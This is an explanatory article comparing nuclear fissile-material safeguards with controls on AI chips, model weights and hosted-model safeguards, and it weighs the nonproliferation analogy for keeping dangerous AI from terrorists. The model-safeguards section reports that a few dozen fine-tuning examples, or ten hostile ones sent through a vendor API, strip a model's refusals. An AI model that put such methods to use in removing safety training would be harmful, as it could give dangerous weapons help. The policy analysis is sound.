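# Controlling access to AI capabilities compared with controlling fissile material

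## How fissile material is controlled and how access to AI models is restricted

Controlling access to artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities means limiting who can build, run or get help from AI systems that could assist in serious harm, such as making a pathogen or attacking a power grid's computers. Some strategists would model these limits on nuclear nonproliferation, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons from states and groups that lack them. Nonproliferation works mainly by guarding a small class of metals. With AI, governments and companies can try to guard the specialised chips that models run on, guard a trained model's files, or restrict the help that a model gives its users.

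Nuclear controls are older than restrictions on AI access. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their civilian nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. The agency uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called IAEA safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) attributes that number to a robust nonproliferation regime.

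### Fissile material and the plants that make it

In a nuclear explosion, neutrons split atomic nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain this chain reaction fast enough to explode. Almost none of it occurs naturally in usable form. Mined uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains the reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain it.

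Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass, typically by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. *Fissile Materials Basics*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and a skilled builder with enough of it could make a weapon at any level in that range, though weapon programmes typically enrich it to 90% or more.

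Plutonium, unlike uranium, occurs in nature only in traces, but it forms inside any uranium-fueled reactor when uranium-238 captures neutrons. The used fuel is intensely radioactive, and the plutonium in it is mixed with uranium and waste. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it and separates the plutonium chemically, behind thick shielding that protects the workers. The United States developed the method during the Second World War and used some of the plutonium it recovered in the Nagasaki bomb.

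Few such plants exist. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) counts 18 civilian enrichment plants in operation in 2012, along with five commercial reprocessing plants and three that turned plutonium into reactor fuel. These plants are also expensive. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of nonproliferation experts, estimates that running Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho over a 40-year life would cost about ¥8 trillion more than leaving it idle and storing the used fuel.

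Producing fissile material is easier to detect than assembling a weapon. Allison and Herzog point out that enrichment and reprocessing either need large, visible infrastructure or give off detectable emissions, whereas a team can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory or across several sites. Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore concentrate on the production of the material, the stage that outsiders are most likely to notice.

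### How much is enough

The IAEA judges how large a loss of nuclear material matters by using a "significant quantity". The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched below 20%, it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, because that material would need further enrichment first.

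*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections, not the minimum a bomb requires, as people often assume. It includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacture. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore calculates that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, at a cost that its member states would argue over. The threshold therefore depends on budgets as well as physics. US domestic rules also sort material by weight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* puts 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, in the top category.

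The IAEA considers time as well as weight. It estimates how long a state with its facilities ready and its methods tested would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, pure compounds such as plutonium oxide one to three weeks, used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency needs to detect diversion sooner for materials that take less time to convert. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect a sudden diversion within a month.

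### Balancing the books

Material accountancy, the core of IAEA safeguards, means measuring nuclear material in, out and in stock, so that a loss shows as a gap in the books. Kuperman and colleagues liken it to an audit. The plant's operator draws up a balance for a set period, and the IAEA independently checks at least some of the figures. The gap has a formula:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

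Receipts here include all increases, even material the site itself produces, and shipments include all decreases, even measured waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg. It should have 350 kg left, according to its books. If the staff then clean out the equipment, measure what is there and find 310 kg, the material unaccounted for is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

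Whether a 40 kg difference between recorded and measured material is alarming depends on the material's form. Where a site holds only separate, identifiable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a difference of exactly zero and investigates anything else. At a reprocessing plant, which handles liquids and powders, the agency always expects some difference because powder sticks in pores and corners of the equipment, scrap and waste are hard to measure, and instruments have errors. Occasionally the difference is negative, meaning that more plutonium was measured than recorded. It is impossible to tell an innocent discrepancy from a theft using the accounts alone. Someone has to trace the cause, which can require dismantling part of the plant.

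The size of the plant makes this worse. The IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* works through the figures for Rokkasho, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel is plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kg would pass through annually. The overall measurement uncertainty is also about 1%, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not show whether a shortfall of 80 kg was theft or ordinary error.

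Inspectors can reliably detect only a still larger loss. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of catching a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of the spread of random errors, inspectors must ignore any gap smaller than about 1.6 standard deviations, or 132 kg, to keep false alarms down to 5%. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.6 standard deviations, for a total of about 263 kg, to be detected 95% of the time. Kuperman and colleagues report a similar figure for a plant of this size, 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, the loss of a single significant quantity would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

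Lowering the alarm threshold catches more thefts but also causes more false alarms that stop the plant. Kuperman and colleagues warn that if false alarms are frequent, operators may start to ignore them or switch the system off. The IAEA has acknowledged that it cannot meet the recommended detection rate at such plants, and it adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could do.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

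*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the planners at Rokkasho knew from the start that measurement could not reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity, so the plant also needs other safeguards. It describes more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Twelve cameras overlook the ponds where used fuel is stored. Six underwater cameras confirm that transport casks leave empty, and radiation detectors in the unloading canals register which way each fuel assembly is moving. Seals on tanks and containers show whether someone has opened them, though they cannot prevent it. Inspectors also visit at short notice, take their own samples and compare the plant's operation with what its managers have declared. Ehinger and Johnson rate knowledgeable inspectors on site as the most valuable resource.

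These additions also have limits. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover everything. Commercial secrecy can also restrict inspections. In 2004 Brazil at first kept IAEA inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant, and they found large parts of the site behind walls and coverings before the two sides reached an agreement. The worst failure involved undeclared material. In 1991 the world learned of an extensive secret nuclear programme in Iraq, which IAEA safeguards had largely missed because inspectors concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access in states that accept it.

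Even with those failures, the system works as well as it does because of certain properties of the material:

- It is scarce, since nature provides almost none in usable form.
- It is costly to make, and the plants that make it are large.
- It is countable, in kilograms that mean the same thing in every country.
- It is often detectable, through its radiation or through the plants that produce it.
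- A theft leaves less behind, so the owner has at least a chance of noticing.

Together these properties make fissile material fairly excludable, which means that its holders can keep others away from it.

### Chips and computing power

The industrial stage of AI development is training. Developers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, mostly descendants of graphics processors, working together in data centres. People in the field call this processing power "compute" and measure the total in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations.

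Compute attracts regulators because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, according to the literature summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A big training run draws a lot of electricity in one place, a government can license or forbid the sale of advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count chips and operations. Some strategists argue from these traits that governments should control chips as they control uranium. Computing power is also concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China.

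The main control so far is on exports. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which the rules defined by performance thresholds. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Export rules apply at the point of sale and provide no way to check where a chip goes afterwards. In a case Gomes describes, the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips under false shipping papers. Buyers can also rent chips from a cloud provider without possessing them, so some proposals would have providers check who their large customers are, much as banks do.

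Tools for monitoring how chips are used are at very different stages of development. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and Ansari considers those records usable now. Software that distinguishes AI training from other workloads reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their workloads. Power meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. The closest equivalent to a seal on nuclear material would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counted its operations. Nvidia's H100 contains performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A proper meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread enough. None of the governments that Ansari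 reviews has an independent technical means of verifying the compute figures that developers report.

### Weights and hosted access

Training produces a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model. A developer may spend a fortune on chips and electricity to train the model, but copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a consumer drive. Running it at a useful speed still requires powerful hardware, although smaller models, or versions that store each number less precisely, can run on a home computer.

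A developer can let others use a model in two broad ways. With hosted access, users send requests over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), and the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer can see the requests, change the rules quickly and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Gomes stresses that people can then run and adapt the model on their own machines without depending on a central provider. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. By the end of that year, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, carried more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of other people's releases.

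A company keeps a model's weights private by not publishing them and by securing the computers that store them. Weights have no equivalent of nuclear material accountancy. The company can log who opens a file and how much data leaves its network, but copying the file leaves the original unchanged, and a stolen copy works just as well.

### Model safeguards

Developers of hosted models also restrict what the model will do for different users. They use several layers of model safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help and share only a name with IAEA safeguards. Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and trains it to refuse certain kinds of question. The developer may also check who the user is, so that a vetted laboratory can get answers that an anonymous account cannot. When a user sends a request, a filter examines it and may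 block it. If the request gets through, the model either answers or declines, and a second filter can catch a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring accounts over time may reveal a pattern that no single message would.

Most of these layers depend on the developer's own machines. When someone downloads an open-weight model, the trained refusals come with the file, but the filters, identity checks and monitoring do not unless the new host installs its own. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can remove the refusals. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. Hosted models are also vulnerable where developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues used ten hostile examples to undo the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5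 Turbo through the company's own API, for less than $0.20.

### The objects of control side by side

Chips, weights and help from a model differ from one another about as much as they differ from uranium, so the table compares each with fissile material separately. The last column refers to hosted access, because a person who runs an open-weight model at home can get help from it without anyone's permission.

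| Property | Fissile material | Chips | Model weights | Help from a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Metal, powder or solution | Manufactured hardware | A file of numbers | Text, code or actions |
| Scarcity | Almost none in nature in usable form | Few firms make the most advanced chips | Scarce only while the holder keeps every copy private | As scarce as the developer's rules make it |
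| Cost of making more | High for every kilogram | High for every chip | High for the first copy, close to nothing for the next | Low for each answer |
| Unit of account | Kilograms, with agreed significant quantities | Chips, chip-hours and operations | Copies, though a single copy is enough | Requests and accounts, with no agreed measure of danger |
| Signs visible from outside | Large plants, emissions, radiation | Power use and heat from big clusters | None while the file sits in storage | Few outside the developer's own logs |
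| What a loss leaves behind | A smaller stock | A missing chip | The original, intact | A user who keeps the answer |
| Main controls | Material accountancy, seals, cameras, inspections | Export licences, customer checks, cloud records | Computer security and the choice not to publish | Model safeguards |

The AI columns also depend on one another. Someone with capable weights and enough chips doesn't need hosted access, so they can avoid its filters and identity checks. Someone with the weights but only a home computer has to use a smaller or slower model, and someone with neither weights nor chips can still use a hosted one. A state needs chips in bulk to train its own leading model, but a terrorist who wants a single set of instructions may need only an account and a question that gets past the filters.

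## The view that dangerous AI should be controlled as nuclear material is

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. The paper is a national security strategy, and its chapter on nonproliferation is about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The three fear that AI could help such actors make a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

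### Why terrorists need a different policy from rival states

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between great powers. They expect that any state trying to dominate the others through AI would face sabotage of its data centres, and that this threat would hold most governments back. Deterrence works by changing a rival's intentions, and only if the rival has something to lose and acts to protect it. Terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to limit what terrorists are able to do, whatever they intend.

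Their main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more damage if an AI model gave it step-by-step advice on how to design a pathogen, find materials and spread the pathogen, because pathogens multiply after release. They add that by early 2025 some leading models without bioweapons safeguards outperformed experts on many virology tests. Test scores alone don't show how much such a model would help people who still have to do the laboratory work.

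The same models could help defenders, so the case for restriction depends on which side gains more. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers do, at least in these two fields. Developing a treatment for a new pathogen takes much longer than releasing the pathogen. Power and water systems often run software that has gone unpatched for years, because operators can't interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defenders are better placed with frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser, and they would let technologies that favour defence spread widely. They would restrict only capabilities that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe, which would leave most uses of AI unrestricted.

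### Chips as enriched uranium

The strategy has three parts, each with a historical parallel. "Compute security" covers chips, "information security" covers model weights and research, and "AI security" covers what models will do for their users.

The paper compares only chips with nuclear material. The goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The paper points out that both take a difficult and expensive industrial process to make. It also argues that the amount of compute largely determines how capable a model is, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb, and cites a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think that a group without many chips can't train a leading model of its own. There is less reason to think that chip controls would stop a group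 that gets hold of a finished model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

To keep track of chips, Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would then visit data centres and compare the chips they found with the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras of the kind the IAEA uses would show whether the chips were still there, and satellite images would help find undeclared data centres. Owners would have to retire old chips under supervision so nobody could quietly resell them.

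Tracking chips is the closest that AI policy comes to nuclear material accountancy, and in one respect it would be easier. Each chip is a separate item that can carry a serial number, so the recorded count should match the physical count exactly, as it does for sealed fuel assemblies.

Unlike uranium, chips could also transmit information about themselves. Exchanging signals with several landmarks at known locations and measuring the delays would show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a landmark within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of it. Real networks are slower, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the method could place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received fresh authorisation, or block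 connections to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues believe firmware updates could add such features without redesigning the hardware. They still expect some smuggling and regard the features as a supplement to export controls.

### The comparison between uranium and compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had already made the comparison in more detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which a plant enriches to a low or high level. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor them.

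The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison between chips and uranium is inexact. Chips do the processing, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. A government that tracks every centrifuge still has to guard the uranium already enriched, and the AI equivalent of that uranium is a file of model weights. Argüello (2025), who chairs a foundation in Buenos Aires that works on nuclear security, draws the same parallel in *Safety is not Enough*, where she calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. She also describes the nuclear analogy as "a warning, not a template" and concedes that weights are neither scarce nor hard to copy.

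Comparing chips to centrifuges suggests one useful measure. Nuclear inspectors track "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which depends mainly on its enrichment capacity. AI allows a similar estimate. An Nvidia H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A thousand of them would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and ten thousand would need 29 days. A regulator who knew how many chips a group had could estimate how soon it could train a model of a given size. The estimate would need constant revision because better training methods reduce the number of operations required.

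Sastry and colleagues see one clear advantage of chip controls over nuclear controls, which is that regulators would have fewer firms to watch. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The equipment and materials covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

They also acknowledge where the comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at ports and borders, and inspectors can't identify them by their emissions as they can uranium and plutonium. A capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium, so it is harder to infer what its owner wants it for. The nuclear rules emerged piecemeal over decades, largely in response to crises.

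The most serious limit Sastry and colleagues concede is that the release of model weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Leaked weapon designs did not wreck the nonproliferation regime, because knowing how a nuclear weapon is designed has often not been enough to build one. But released weights would let someone with moderate machine-learning skills skip the expensive training. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to set up controls early, before dangerous weights are widely available.

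People who hold this view still take some encouragement from the nuclear record. Nobody has carried out an act of nuclear terrorism in the nearly 80 years since the first weapons, and they think the controls probably deserve some of the credit. It is hard to tell how much from the record alone, because building a bomb is also difficult and few groups have tried.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would check how each country regulates its leading AI developers. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that passed its checks could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave every such chip a unique identity, then add records of each transfer, random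 audits and eventually security features on the chips.

Belfield assumes that the best models will keep needing much more compute. He suggests that by 2030 a single training run could use 5 gigawatts of power, and that only the very largest companies and states could afford one. He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. The plan would bind governments and large companies, so it would affect a terrorist only indirectly, by changing which models exist and who holds them.

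### Model weights as weapons secrets

Hendrycks and colleagues put model weights in a different category from chips. They liken weights and unpublished research ideas to secret information about weapons of mass destruction, such as the design details of nuclear weapons and protocols for making biological ones. Governments protect such information by vetting and monitoring the people who have access to it. If someone publishes a bioweapon "cookbook", anyone can use it from then on, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the same is true of weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who reject a simple choice between open and closed AI in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), also warn that developers cannot recall a released model.

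Hendrycks and colleagues propose a lower security standard than the nuclear comparison might suggest. They call it "implausible" that AI companies could keep out a superpower's spies. Trying would take years, and companies would have to move their staff to an isolated site and dismiss many of them. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. They therefore aim only to stop well-funded terrorist groups and insiders, including employees who might leak model weights because they believe everyone should have them. Most of their proposed measures are familiar, such as multi-factor authentication, strict limits on who can access the weights, and background checks with government help.

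Belfield reported that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules on how companies must secure model weights.

On this view, theft by a rival state is tolerable because terrorists are far more likely than states to build bioweapons. But a state that steals model weights might guard them badly or publish them, so the lower security standard is safe only if rival governments also want to keep the weights from terrorists.

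Computer security does not help when a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that open-weight models have clear benefits, including for safety research, and want developers to weigh the risks and benefits of each release. They warn that a released model loses its safeguards and monitoring, that users can train it further on dangerous material, and that later improvements may make it more capable than it was when its developer tested it. For the worst cases, they propose an international red line prohibiting the release of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

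They draw this idea from the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a weak precedent. The convention has no inspectorate, and in their own comparison of historical approaches they class it as "low control", a step below the IAEA model they favour. A red line for AI would need someone to test models before release, because no penalty afterwards could recover the weights.

### Model safeguards as industrial safety and DNA screening

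For models that stay on the developer's machines, Hendrycks and colleagues draw parallels with industry. Some chemical plants automatically inject a neutraliser if someone extracts a hazardous substance without authorisation. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and refuse orders for known pathogens. AI developers could similarly filter requests and answers, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. They report that some protected models withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through. A single success could be enough for a terrorist, but thousands of failed attempts give the developer a chance to notice and close the account.

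Identity checks are meant to keep these restrictions from blocking legitimate science. A virologist could apply for fuller access, much as laboratories must get authorisation to handle hazardous biological materials, and the company could withdraw that access if she misused it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to test model safeguards before release, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They would not require developers to get government approval, as nuclear operators must, because they doubt that agencies could keep up with methods that change every year. Instead, they would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause major harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. This would give the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards.

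DNA screening is patchy. The Belfer Center points out that US rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier, so a buyer can look for one that doesn't check. Similarly, users whose requests are refused by one AI model can look for a less guarded one. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies criticizes reliance on companies' own restraint. It says several leading developers have added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons, but the industry has often stopped short of limiting products that make money. The center wants a standing forum where developers and outside experts decide together which capabilities need limits.

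### How imperfect layers add up

None of the three levers has to work perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which each layer has holes but few hazards pass through all of them. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

The layers protect much less when one event defeats several of them at once, as happens when someone downloads an open-weight model. They protect best against people who have to use a hosted model, so the strategy depends heavily on keeping the most dangerous weights private.

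The paper does not expect the layers to hold forever. It describes nonproliferation as a way to gain time to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to block, withstand and recover from attacks, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and strengthening critical infrastructure. Sastry and colleagues likewise expect cheaper hardware and better software to weaken controls on compute. They want society to use the most powerful computers to develop defences while access to those computers is still controlled.

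### Why rivals might cooperate

No government can keep AI chips and model weights from terrorists if another government lets them spread. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent for cooperation, the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, named after the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left behind poorly secured enriched uranium and chemical weapons, and the United States helped its former enemy contain them. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the United States acted out of self-preservation. They suggest that if it began to treat advanced chips like fissile material, China might do the same for its own reasons.

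In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks argued that neither superpower benefits from terrorists having advanced biological or hacking skills. His interviewer asked whether China might let capable AI reach militants in the Middle East to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this unlikely for biological capabilities, since a pathogen could evolve. He added that a state would struggle to pass on some advanced capabilities without others because they are so entangled.

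The Nunn–Lugar programme shows that rivals can cooperate on dangerous materials, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Russia was short of money, and the material was a liability it did not want to share. Chinese companies, by contrast, publish capable models to win users.

American officials took up the shared-interest argument in 2026. In May, Lawder of Reuters reported that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. According to Semafor, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Some critics feared that talks with China could backfire. Before another round of talks in September, Bessent said he expected to discuss both open and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. That week, the Chinese Foreign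 Ministry called for "open and inclusive" AI development and warned against "fear-mongering".

Bessent's concern about open models resembles that of Hendrycks and colleagues. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), he described Chinese models as 80 or 90% as powerful as American ones, without guardrails, and available anywhere in the world. He said the September talks had covered terrorists' use of AI for cyber or biological attacks, and that the United States should also worry more about resilience.

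The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), so they left out the part of the strategy that most resembles nuclear material control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' summit that followed produced no formal AI agreement. The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which would help them talk in an emergency but would not oblige either to track chips or keep weights private.

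## The view that AI has nothing like uranium to control

The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues needs something that governments can withhold from terrorists. Other writers, including Horowitz and Kahn (2025) in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that AI offers any such thing. Michael Horowitz directs an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They were responding to AI executives such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have suggested an international agency modelled on the IAEA.

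Horowitz and Kahn see three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses, has no essential input that a few holders can keep from everyone else, and gains strategic value gradually as it improves. The second difference matters most for keeping AI from terrorists, because it determines whether control is possible.

### Civil and military uses

The dominant strategic use of nuclear technology is weapons. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, so broad limits on it would restrict much harmless work. They add that many things help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, including more physics PhDs, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons. The comparison with degrees understates the problem, because a model can advise thousands of people at once, while a degree trains one person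 over several years.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that regulators can separate peaceful from dangerous uses of nuclear technology, but not of AI. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. These countries receive fuel for ordinary light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors, which are better suited to making plutonium. They can therefore have nuclear electricity without the steps that lead to a bomb. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists make new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

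The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less firm than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but Japan built its Rokkasho plant to recover plutonium for civilian fuel. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% can also enrich it to 90%. The advantage of nuclear inspectors is instead that they can measure enrichment, whereas nobody can take a similar reading from a file of model weights. Testers have to run the model and examine its outputs, which further training can change.

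Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that they want to restrict only a few capabilities. A developer can do that while users reach the model through its servers, but not once it has published the weights.

### Excludable inputs and the export cartel

Few countries can make plutonium or enriched uranium, so Horowitz and Kahn describe the nonproliferation regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". Its members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that buyers cannot get elsewhere. Otherwise, a member that refuses a sale loses a customer and achieves little else.

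Chips come closest to meeting this condition. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this concentration will last. Export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop substitutes, and the expertise to make slightly less advanced chips is already spreading. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn also cite large-scale smuggling as evidence that chips are hard to withhold. Smuggling alone doesn't show that controls have failed, because a country that has to smuggle chips may still get fewer of them, later and at a higher price.

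The case against a cartel is stronger for model weights and technical knowledge, which people can copy without limit. Companies also have a commercial reason to distribute their models as widely as possible. A leak from any one member would defeat a cartel in weights, because one published copy can supply everyone, whereas a thief who robs one uranium store gets only what was in it. If ten developers hold equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its weights private for a year, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

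The point about substitutes is the most serious for counterterrorism. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if open-weight models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the leading companies won't prevent the uses that matter. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for one attack, so controls on the best models would help only until an open-weight model reached that level.

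Control is still possible before a developer publishes a model's weights. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful model. But she compares the heads of leading AI companies to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each makes release decisions that could affect millions of people. A government that wants to stop dangerous weights from spreading would have to influence those few people before they publish. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control at publication, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

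The cartel also explains only part of the nuclear record. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973 and that many others could follow as costs fell. Of those eight, China, India and Israel have them today. South Africa built some and gave them up. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any, though they had the industry to try. Withholding material can't fully explain their restraint, which also reflected alliances and domestic politics. So the spread of a technology isn't inevitable just because more countries could afford it. This is little comfort with terrorists, who have no alliances to protect and may not want to show restraint.

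A regime can also control materials that have many civilian uses, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does by monitoring the precursors of chemical weapons. Ansari reports that some researchers see the organisation as a strong model for governing compute. Its approach doesn't solve the problem of controlling weights, because weights, unlike precursors, aren't used up when someone uses them.

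### Strategic value that grows by degrees

Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much a country's first weapon matters. They compare AI instead to electricity, machine guns and aircraft carriers, whose value depends on how well they perform. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

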